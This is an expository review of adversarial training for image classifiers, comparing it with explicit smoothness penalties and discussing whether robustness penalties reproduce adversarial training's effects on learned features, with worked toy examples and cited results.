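# Representational effects of adversarial training and whether explicit penalties reproduce them

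## Adversarial training, explicit penalties and learned representations

Adversarial training teaches a neural network using inputs that an algorithm has each altered, within a small size limit, to make the network fail. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier give a confident wrong answer, and adversarially trained networks resist such changes much better. They also seem to respond to different things than ordinary networks do. Their internal features look more meaningful to people, carry over well to new tasks, and may have more to do with an object's shape than with its texture.

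A more direct way to make a network less sensitive is to add an explicit penalty, which is a term in the training loss that grows with some measurable quantity, such as the size of the weights or the steepness of the loss. Whether a penalty can reproduce the effects of adversarial training is an old question with two parts, since a penalty might give the same robustness but leave the network with different features. Researchers disagree about both parts, partly over the evidence and partly over which methods count as penalties.

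### Training on the worst case

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024), a standard Swin-B, a widely used image network, labelled 84.84% of the test photographs correctly. It labelled none correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, although the attacks could shift each colour value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. An adversarially trained Swin-B labelled 76.86% of the clean photographs correctly, about eight points fewer than the standard network, and 56.16% under the same attacks.

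The usual statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The inner maximum is taken at the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at that perturbation. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm. In the maximum norm, each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. The Euclidean norm instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes to ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes,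 the usual budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and takes a step that raises the loss. In the maximum norm, this step moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves to the nearest permitted point. It then repeats the gradient step from the new point. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they think a gradient-based attacker is unlikely to do much better.

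The drawback is that each PGD step needs its own gradient, so training with K steps takes roughly K times as much computation as ordinary training. The related fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes a single step of full size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM, based on reasoning about linear models.

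### A classifier with two weights

A linear classifier with two inputs illustrates their argument. Let the weights be w = (2, −1), so that the score is 2x₁ − x₂, and let a positive score mean class A. The point (0.5, 0.8) belongs to class A and has a score of 0.2. This score in favour of the correct class is the margin. An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most 0.1 (a maximum-norm limit) lowers x₁ by 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.2, and raises x₂ by 0.1, which reduces it by another 0.1. The margin falls by 0.3, to −0.1, and the classifier no longer predicts class A.

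No perturbation within the budget does more damage than this one. The drop equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 1), and it is the same at every input. With many inputs the sum gets large: a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and thousands of tiny changes, each with the sign that hurts most, add up to a big change in the score. In a linear model, then, robustness is a matter of weight size alone, provided that one measures size against the margin. (Doubling both weights doubles the drop, but it doubles the margin too and changes no decision.)

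Adversarial training of a linear classifier is ordinary training with the same amount, ε‖w‖₁, subtracted from every example's margin. This resembles weight decay, the standard penalty on the size of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the penalty in adversarial training is inside the loss, so it fades once the model classifies an example with enough margin, whereas weight decay is added to the loss and applies however large the margin is. The resemblance is weaker still in deep networks, where weight decay has been a poor way to improve robustness.

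### The same idea in a deep network

A deep network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss nearly is. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, used this to carry the linear result over:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*$$

The worst-case loss is roughly the clean loss plus ε times the size of the input gradient. The star marks the dual norm, which is the largest first-order increase in loss that a perturbation of size one can cause. If the maximum norm limits the attacker, the dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, as in the two-weight example; if the Euclidean norm does, the dual norm is also Euclidean. The input gradient plays the role that the weights played in that example, but it varies from input to input.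 Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs amounts, to first order, to adding a penalty of ε/2 times this dual norm to the clean loss.

The formula relies on a first-order approximation, and the two-weight classifier shows how that approximation can hold or fail. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the clean loss at the input above is 0.598, and the formula predicts a worst-case loss of 0.733, close to the true value of 0.744. Multiplying both weights by 50 changes neither the classifier's decisions nor the perturbations that flip a label. But the margin at this input is now 10, where the loss is almost flat, so the formula predicts a worst-case loss of 0.0007 when the true value is 5.0. The input gradient is about two hundred times smaller than before, even though the classifier is just as easy to fool.

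The approximation can also fail in deep networks because the loss can curve within the budget. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) measured this nonlinearity as the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the true loss and its linear prediction. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, networks trained against one or two PGD steps had gaps of around 10, while those trained against four or more had gaps of around 0.1. They also proved that the rise in loss under attack is at most the rise predicted by the gradient plus this gap. A small gradient therefore guarantees little by itself, since a large gap may still let the loss rise.

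The range over which the linear approximation holds depends on the network and the data. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, studied ReLU networks, whose units output either zero or their input unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear, up to a constant, until a perturbation switches some unit on or off. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a penalty along sensitive directions that they computed from the weights and the pattern of active units. These networks matched ones trained with 40 PGD steps for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's Euclidean length, but did worse on larger perturbations. A method that relies on local linearity ought to fail in about this way, though digits are an easy case and the limit may well be different for photographs.

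### Gradient masking

If the weights in the example grow by a factor of 5,000 instead of 50, the gradient at that input becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, although the same perturbation of 0.1 still flips the label. This is an extreme case of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust in a careless test because its gradients are useless to an attacker, even though harmful perturbations still exist.

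The mistake used to be common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. They also listed warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack succeeding more often than an iterative one, or random search finding harmful perturbations where gradient search finds none. PGD-based adversarial training showed none of these signs, and they judged it free of masking.

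Adversarial training with a weak inner search, however, can produce a network that resists the attack used in training but fails against others. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) followed a CIFAR-10 network through one-step training and saw its accuracy against ten-step PGD drop from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (a single pass through the training data). The network still resisted the one-step attack it was trained on, and its accuracy against a weak three-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss surface of such a network was so curved that, after training at 8/255, the network withstood one-step perturbations of 6/255 but failed at 2/255.

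Penalties on the input gradient are more directly exposed to the same problem, because they shrink the gradient that an attacker follows. When a paper reports that a penalty has matched adversarial training, the strength of the attack used in the test matters as much as the score.

### Which methods count as penalties

Explicit penalties differ in what one has to compute. Parameter penalties, such as weight decay and a global spectral penalty, need only the weights. A global spectral penalty penalizes the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The product of these norms across the layers is an upper bound on how much the whole network can stretch any perturbation at any input, but this bound can be far too high. For example, if one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer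 does the reverse, the two layers together change nothing, but the product of their spectral norms is 100.

Derivative penalties use derivatives of the network or its loss at the training inputs. The input-gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the loss gradient at each clean input, and it doesn't train the network on perturbed images. Other penalties use the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all the outputs with respect to all the inputs, or the curvature of the loss. In the comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, an input-gradient penalty took five passes through the network for each batch of images, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps.

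Output-change penalties use perturbed images. They find a direction in which the network is sensitive, perturb the image in that direction, and penalize the change in output. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) finds this direction without using the label, so it also works on unlabelled data. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, whose loss has one term for accuracy on clean inputs and another that pushes the decision boundary away from the data by keeping predictions on clean and attacked inputs close together. The method of Qin and colleagues also belongs in this group because it needs an inner search for the point where the linear prediction is least accurate.

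The methods in this last group are nearly the same as adversarial training. The inner search is much the same, but the attacked input enters through an added term instead of the classification loss. These methods are also closely related to the derivative penalties. As Pan notes, the squared difference between a network's outputs on a clean and an attacked input is a finite-difference estimate of a derivative along the attack. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that under certain conditions one form of adversarial training is equivalent to a penalty on the Jacobian at the data.

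Papers differ on what counts as an explicit penalty. *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (Wen, Li and Jia, 2020) includes virtual adversarial training and local linearization, and distinguishes them from adversarial training proper, which requires the network to classify the attacked input correctly. Under that definition, it would not be surprising for some penalty to match adversarial training, because some penalties already contain most of it, including the search for an adversarial perturbation. Parameter penalties and penalties on derivatives at clean inputs do not use that search, so they are a better test of whether explicit penalties can reproduce the effects of adversarial training.

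### Smoothness and representation

A penalty that passes that test for robustness could still produce different features from adversarial training, as the two-weight classifier shows. The weights (2, −1), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) all lose 0.3 of margin to an attacker with a budget of 0.1, so a penalty on the sum of absolute weights is the same for all three. But the second classifier ignores x₁, and the third weighs both inputs equally. Smoothness is how much the output changes when the input changes a little, while what people mean by representation is closer to which parts of the input affect the output.

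"Representation" is a loose term, so it is safest to define it by what researchers measure. They use four kinds of measurement, which need not agree. They plot the input gradient as a picture and see whether it resembles the object in the image or looks like noise. They examine hidden features, the activity of units in the layers between input and output, to find out what each unit responds to and how much the features interfere with one another. They test transfer by reusing the trained layers on a new task and measuring accuracy. They also show the network images whose shape suggests one class and whose texture suggests another, and record whether its classification follows shape or texture.

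Evidence about smoothness is easily mistaken for evidence about representation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average input-gradient size (the sum of absolute entries) of 3,892 for the standard Swin-B and 37 for the adversarially trained one, which is a difference in smoothness. They also observed that the gradients of robust networks look like the input image, with most of their weight on its edges. This is a fact about representation, and gradient sizes alone would not show it. Measurements inside the network can also be about smoothness only. Wen and colleagues found that adversarial training evens out how strongly most layers respond to changes in different directions and makes the network less confident, but this finding alone does not establish what the layers respond to.

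There are three competing views of how robustness and representation are connected. The first is that adversarial training changes which features a network uses, because patterns that a small perturbation can reverse become useless for predicting the label. On this view, a penalty on sensitivity alone need not have the same effect. The second is that adversarial training is itself a data-dependent penalty, so an explicit penalty applied to the same data should reproduce its results. The third is that robustness changes a network's input gradients however the network became robust, and the training method matters only through the robustness it achieves.

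## The view that adversarial training changes which features a network uses

Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT developed this view in a series of papers in 2018 and 2019. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that robust classifiers learn "fundamentally different feature representations" from ordinary ones. Ordinary training increases a network's reliance on any pattern that helps predict the label, even one too faint for a person to see, whereas adversarial training favours patterns that still predict the label under attack.

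### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues made the argument precise with an artificial data set. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of x₁ gives the right label for 95% of clean examples, while the sign of any one weak input does so for only about 51%. But averaging the 10,000 weak inputs shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03 in the direction of the label, so the sign of the average is right for about 99.9% of clean examples, which makes it more accurate than x₁.

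Suppose an attacker can change every input by up to 0.06. Moving each weak input by 0.06 against the label turns its mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak inputs are distributed as if the example came from the other class. Their average then has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. The attack can't flip the sign of x₁, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

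Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier, however it is trained, with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this attacker. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is at most 19% accurate under attack, and more training data would not raise that limit. They also proved that, for η of at least 4/√d, a standard linear classifier trained with weight decay is more than 99% accurate on clean data and less than 1% accurate under attack. With adversarial training, the same classifier puts no weight on the weak inputs and has an accuracy of p both on clean data and under attack.

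They found a similar pattern in real data when they trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on the perturbation budget. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one, so for this task at least, selecting the features was enough to make the classifier robust without adversarial training.

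### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the toy example into general definitions. A feature is any function f that maps an input to a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels of ±1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho$$

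It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still does so after the worst perturbation in the permitted set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even at γ = 0, so an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative. In the example above, the attack lowers the usefulness of x₁ from 0.9 to 0.84 and that of each weak input from 0.03 to −0.03.

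The definitions of robust and non-robust features are looser than the idea behind them. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called them vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features in this sense, and every robust feature has a matching non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the data. The case for the view therefore rests mostly on two experiments by Ilyas and colleagues.

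### Training on rebuilt images

In the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 image classifier. For each training image, they picked a random second training image and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the first image. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Features that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as they were in the random image, where they are unrelated to the new label. The researchers then trained a new network on the adjusted images using standard training. As a control, they repeated the procedure using a standard network to adjust the images. They tested all the networks on the original test images, with attacks limited in the Euclidean norm.

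| How the network was trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

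The third network was trained without attacks or a robustness penalty, yet it correctly classified almost half the test images when they were attacked at the smaller budget. Using up to 2,500 PGD steps and a different attack loss lowered this accuracy by no more than two percentage points, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. The network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one.

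Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with maximum-norm attacks and found an even larger gap. At 8/255, their network trained on rebuilt images scored 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They think the new network had formed non-robust features again. When they rebuilt the images a second time, using the new network's features, the results looked more like a standard network's than a robust one's. Training on robust images therefore does not guarantee robust features, and something in the training procedure has to keep non-robust features out.

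### Training on images with seemingly wrong labels

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are useful on their own. Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class for each image, used PGD to perturb the image until a standard network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting training images look like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. A new network trained on them still classified 63.3% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the targets were random, and 43.7% when the target was always the class after the original one. Guessing would give 10%.

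The lower number is the stronger evidence. With shifted labels, the visible content of each picture consistently predicts the wrong label, so a network that learned from it would score close to zero on the real test set. This happened when Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead. The new network predicted the true label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%.

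Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the random-label version. Even a small perturbation can leave a trace of a robust feature associated with the target class, and a linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy by learning from these traces. On the shifted-label version, its accuracy was 6.81%, which is below chance, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the result on that version.

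*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raised the more basic objection that the perturbations may be unnecessary. Wallace trained a network for two epochs, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled each with the network's wrong answer. A second network trained only on these unperturbed, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. The labels had passed on information about the first network. The MIT group replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this information is about features, and that it could not help on real images unless the features were useful there.

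### Attacks that use no feature of the data

Nakkiran gave evidence for that reply while arguing against the paper's title. He changed the attack to fool one network while an ensemble of others still classified the image correctly. These perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5% on the true labels, compared with 23.7% for PGD. The labels matched the first network's predictions in both cases, so matching labels alone do not explain what Ilyas and colleagues found. But the result also shows that some adversarial examples depend on quirks of a single network, which Nakkiran called bugs.

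He also built a task with no fragile feature to exploit. The images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. A deep network trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, failed at changes of 0.01. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network. The vulnerability came from the steepness needed to fit the wrong labels, which a smoothness penalty could plausibly prevent.

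Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes of adversarial examples, so the dispute is partly about how common each kind is. Crawford and colleagues measured this by showing each successful adversarial image to four more networks, trained identically from different random starting weights. If the attack changed the average output of these networks by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, it probably exploited a bug. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks at 1/255 met this criterion, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. The measure assumes that networks with different starting weights learn much the same features, which may not hold for every architecture. If the assumption holds here, the feature account describes nearly all successful attacks at the budget that researchers usually test, and bugs matter mainly for very weak attacks.

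### Gradients that look like images

If adversarial training changes a network's features, the change should be visible. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The plots looked like noise for standard networks but followed the object's edges for adversarially trained ones, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. When they ran PGD with a much larger budget than in training, the attacked image often came to look like another class. They called these experiments exploratory and noted that Ross and Doshi-Velez had already seen more human-aligned gradients in digit classifiers trained with an input-gradient penalty.

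Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation for a simple case in which the two classes are Gaussian with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best ordinary classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ, so it relies heavily on directions in which the data vary little, even if the classes differ only slightly there. Adversarial training in the Euclidean norm acts as if the covariance were larger and closer to a multiple of the identity matrix. This reduces the weight on those directions and, in the worst case over μ, turns the gradient towards the line between the class means.

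### Turning features back into pictures

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied hidden features instead of gradients. They changed the pixels of one image until the network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to a target image. With a standard network, the responses matched closely, but the picture still looked like the starting image. With a robust network, the picture came to resemble the target, even when the target belonged to a class the network had never seen. Increasing the activity of a single hidden unit also made a recognisable pattern, such as stripes, appear in the picture.

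Smoothness alone explains part of this result. If small changes to the pixels cannot change the hidden layer's activations much, then matching a distant target requires a large change to the picture. But smoothness does not explain why that change looks like the target rather than strong noise. This resemblance is the better evidence for different features, though it consists mostly of pictures judged by eye.

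Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same property to generate images. They drew a blurry starting image from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the class, then changed its pixels to raise the robust classifier's score for that class. Similar procedures filled in missing regions, turned horses into zebras and sharpened small images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the generated images had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. This score rewards images that a standard classifier labels confidently, and Santurkar and colleagues acknowledged that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower,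 their images scored 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4.

The classifier behind these images had evidently learned a good deal about what objects look like, but it was only 45% accurate at telling 1,000 classes apart. Later image generators also used robust classifiers. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reported that steering the generator with a robust classifier's gradients produced better images than using an ordinary classifier's. *MAGIC* (2022) used a classifier trained with a small perturbation budget, which kept high accuracy and still had structured gradients.

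The features a network uses also change during adversarial training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) tracked features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the network relied on them increasingly until its robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 108. It then largely dropped them, and its robust accuracy fell. Wei and colleagues suggest that a shared feature also raises the score of the wrong class, so once the training loss is low, reducing it further means dropping that feature. The result of comparing adversarial training with a penalty may therefore depend on when training stops.

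### Does smoothness decide which features survive?

Proponents of this view can argue that adversarial training determines which features a network uses, because it tests whether each feature still predicts the label after an attack. A limit on steepness alone does not determine which features the network uses, as the two-weight classifier showed.

The natural objection is that weak features need steep gradients. The classes differ very little along a weak feature, so a network that uses it must change its output a lot over a short distance, which a penalty on steepness discourages. Tsipras and colleagues' own proof supports the objection, because it treats adversarial training of their linear classifier as a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, as in the two-weight example.

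Which features a weight penalty favours, however, depends on the norm it uses. Suppose that a classifier needs an average margin of 1 in the example with 10,000 weak inputs, and ignore for simplicity that the strong feature, x₁, is sometimes wrong. The classifier can reach this margin with a weight of 1 on x₁ alone, or with weights of 1/300 on each of the weak inputs. The sum of absolute weights is 1 for x₁ and about 33 for the weak inputs, so a penalty on this sum favours x₁. The Euclidean norm is 1 for x₁ and about 0.33 for the weak inputs, so weight decay favours the weak inputs, the ones a maximum-norm attacker can reverse.

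Weight decay is appropriate against an attacker limited in the Euclidean norm, who would have to move an example a distance of 3 to cancel the average signal in the weak inputs, but only 1 to cancel x₁. Which features count as robust depends on the attack, and a penalty can select the same features as adversarial training only if it measures steepness in the norm that matches the attack. This is easy in a linear model, but in a deep network an input-gradient penalty matches the attack only to first order.

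Crawford and colleagues report a case in which smoothing did leave the features unchanged. They used sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attacks of 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of successful attacks that exploited bugs fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average perturbation needed to alter the features that networks share stayed at 0.013 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. The gain in robustness therefore came from removing bugs. However, this method smooths the loss with respect to the weights, so the result does not show what a penalty on the input gradient would do.

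## The view that adversarial training is a penalty that depends on the data

Roth and colleagues argued that adversarial training is itself a smoothness penalty that limits how strongly a network's outputs respond to changes to the training images. If so, a penalty that fails to reproduce the effects of adversarial training may fail because it measures smoothness at other inputs.

### The network as a single matrix

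A ReLU network is linear, up to a constant, as long as no unit switches on or off. Setting a layer's inactive units to zero is then the same as multiplying by a fixed diagonal matrix, with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The layers therefore combine into a single matrix, the Jacobian:

$$J(x) = W_L\,\Phi_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1}\cdots\Phi_1(x)\,W_1$$

The W's are the weight matrices of the L layers, and the Φ's are the diagonal matrices. The logits f(x) are the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities. All inputs with the same pattern of active units form a region, and within it f(x + δ) = f(x) + J(x)δ holds exactly.

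The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The data-dependent spectral penalty adds a multiple of σ(J(x))² to the loss at each training image x, where σ(J(x)) is the spectral norm of J(x).

*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) introduced the global spectral penalty, which instead sums the squared spectral norms of the weight matrices. Yoshida and Miyato considered it an advantage that this penalty does not depend on the data, because it therefore limits sensitivity around test images as well as training images. They left Jacobian penalties out of their experiments because those penalties required too much computation.

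Roth and colleagues thought that a penalty on the global spectral norm had a weakness because it ignores the data. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and changes sharply between classes. These sharp transitions make its global spectral norm large, even if they occur where there are no images. A penalty applied only at the training images allows the network to change sharply elsewhere.

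### How to find the most sensitive direction

The usual way to compute a spectral norm is the power method. It starts with a random direction v in input space and repeats two steps:

$$u \leftarrow \frac{J v}{\|J v\|_2}, \qquad v \leftarrow \frac{J^{\top} u}{\|J^{\top} u\|_2}$$

Suppose that J triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. A perturbation in the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) then grows by a factor of 1.97. One round of the iteration multiplies v by J, then by the transpose of J, and rescales the result to unit length. This gives v ≈ (0.99, 0.15) and a factor of 2.97, close to the true spectral norm of 3. In a network, a forward pass does the first multiplication and a backward pass does the second, so there is no need to write out the whole Jacobian.

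PGD has almost the same structure as the power method. A forward pass computes the logits, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits gives u, the direction that raises the loss fastest. A backward pass then computes Jᵀu, the change to the input that pushes the logits furthest in that direction. The power method instead sets u to the direction in which the last perturbation moved the logits.

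This difference disappears if the attacker's loss is the distance between the clean and the perturbed logits. The loss then increases fastest in the direction in which the logits have already moved, which is also the direction the power method uses.

### The theorem and its conditions

Roth and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about the following objectives:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q\Big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(x,y)+\lambda\,\epsilon\,\|J(x)\|_{p,q}\Big]$$

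The left side is a form of adversarial training, and the right side is ordinary training with a penalty on the (p, q) operator norm of the Jacobian. This norm is the largest change in the logits, measured in norm q, that a perturbation of size one in norm p can cause. With p = q = 2, it is the spectral norm. An attacker limited in the maximum norm corresponds to p = ∞.

The theorem has three conditions. The budget ε must be so small that no permitted perturbation leaves the region around x. PGD must take steps of unlimited size, so each step discards the previous perturbation and jumps to the edge of the budget in the new direction. The attacker's loss must be a norm of the change in logits, with p and q each equal to 1, 2 or ∞.

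The best argument for the view is that, under these conditions, PGD and the generalized power method compute the same perturbation at every step, and the two objectives change the weights in the same way. Two networks, one trained with each objective, would end up identical if they started from the same weights and were trained on the same images in the same order. They would have the same features and the same robustness.

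The equivalence also covers the power method's errors. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) examines the power method for p = 2 and q = ∞ on a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged. The correct norm is 2, but with a probability of at least 29.5% the method settles on 1, because it starts closer to the weaker direction and never leaves it. Under the theorem's conditions, PGD would get stuck in the same way. Computing the norm exactly is NP-hard when the attacker is limited in the maximum norm and the logits are measured in the Euclidean norm, so in practice both methods rely on an approximate search.

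However, the theorem uses an unusual form of adversarial training, with a separate loss on the clean image and an adversarial term that ignores the label and measures how far the logits move. This term is already a penalty on output change, and the theorem shows that it is the same as a derivative penalty when the network is linear across the whole perturbation budget.

### Penalties matched on clean accuracy

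Roth and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using a 7-layer convolutional network and WRN-28-10, a larger and more accurate one. For each norm they used the smallest budget at which almost every attack on the standard network succeeded, 1.75 for the Euclidean norm and 8/255 for the maximum norm. They set the strength of each penalty so that clean accuracy was about the same as with adversarial training. Without this step, a penalty might do badly only because it was too weak.

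| Training method | Clean accuracy, 7-layer network | Clean accuracy, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean norm | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| Data-dependent spectral penalty | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial, maximum norm | 82.9% | – |
| Data-dependent operator-norm penalty (for the maximum norm) | 83.0% | – |
| Global spectral penalty | 81.5% | – |

The data-dependent spectral penalty made both networks as robust to ten-step PGD as adversarial training did, over a range of perturbation sizes. The global spectral penalty lowered the 7-layer network's clean accuracy by 12 points and made it hardly more robust than standard training did. Computing the spectral norms of the weight matrices more precisely, with ten rounds of the power method per update instead of one, made no difference. The conclusions were the same for attacks in the maximum norm, and the robustness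 results were similar on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

Ten PGD steps is a fairly weak test by later standards, although Roth and colleagues report that more steps did not change their conclusions. The penalty is less prone to gradient masking than an input-gradient penalty. Scaling up the last layer's weights can hide the loss gradient, but it also enlarges the Jacobian of the logits, which the penalty discourages.

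Roth and colleagues also computed the singular values of the Jacobian of the last hidden layer at 200 test images. Compared with standard training, adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty both made these values much smaller, while the global penalty barely changed them. In all the trained networks, adversarial perturbations pointed mostly along the directions with the largest singular values, as the theory predicts.

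Johnson and Rim found something similar on MNIST, using sensitive directions they computed from the weights and the active units. AutoAttack succeeded against a standard network on 28.01% of images. When they removed the part of each perturbation along these few directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.42%.

Roth and colleagues also measured how much the hidden layer's response to a perturbation differed from the linear prediction. After adversarial training or the data-dependent penalty, the prediction was still accurate at the perturbation size used in training, even in adversarial directions. This matters for the theorem because it means the Jacobian at an image can describe the network well beyond the region around that image.

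Finally, they added noise to inputs and counted how many units kept their state. Both methods enlarged the regions around test images, but neither had any effect around random inputs that did not look like images. This supports the idea that both act mainly where the data are, but the larger regions may have little to do with why the networks are robust. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022), which also penalized the spectral norm of the Jacobian, found that the size of the regions does not necessarily indicate robustness.

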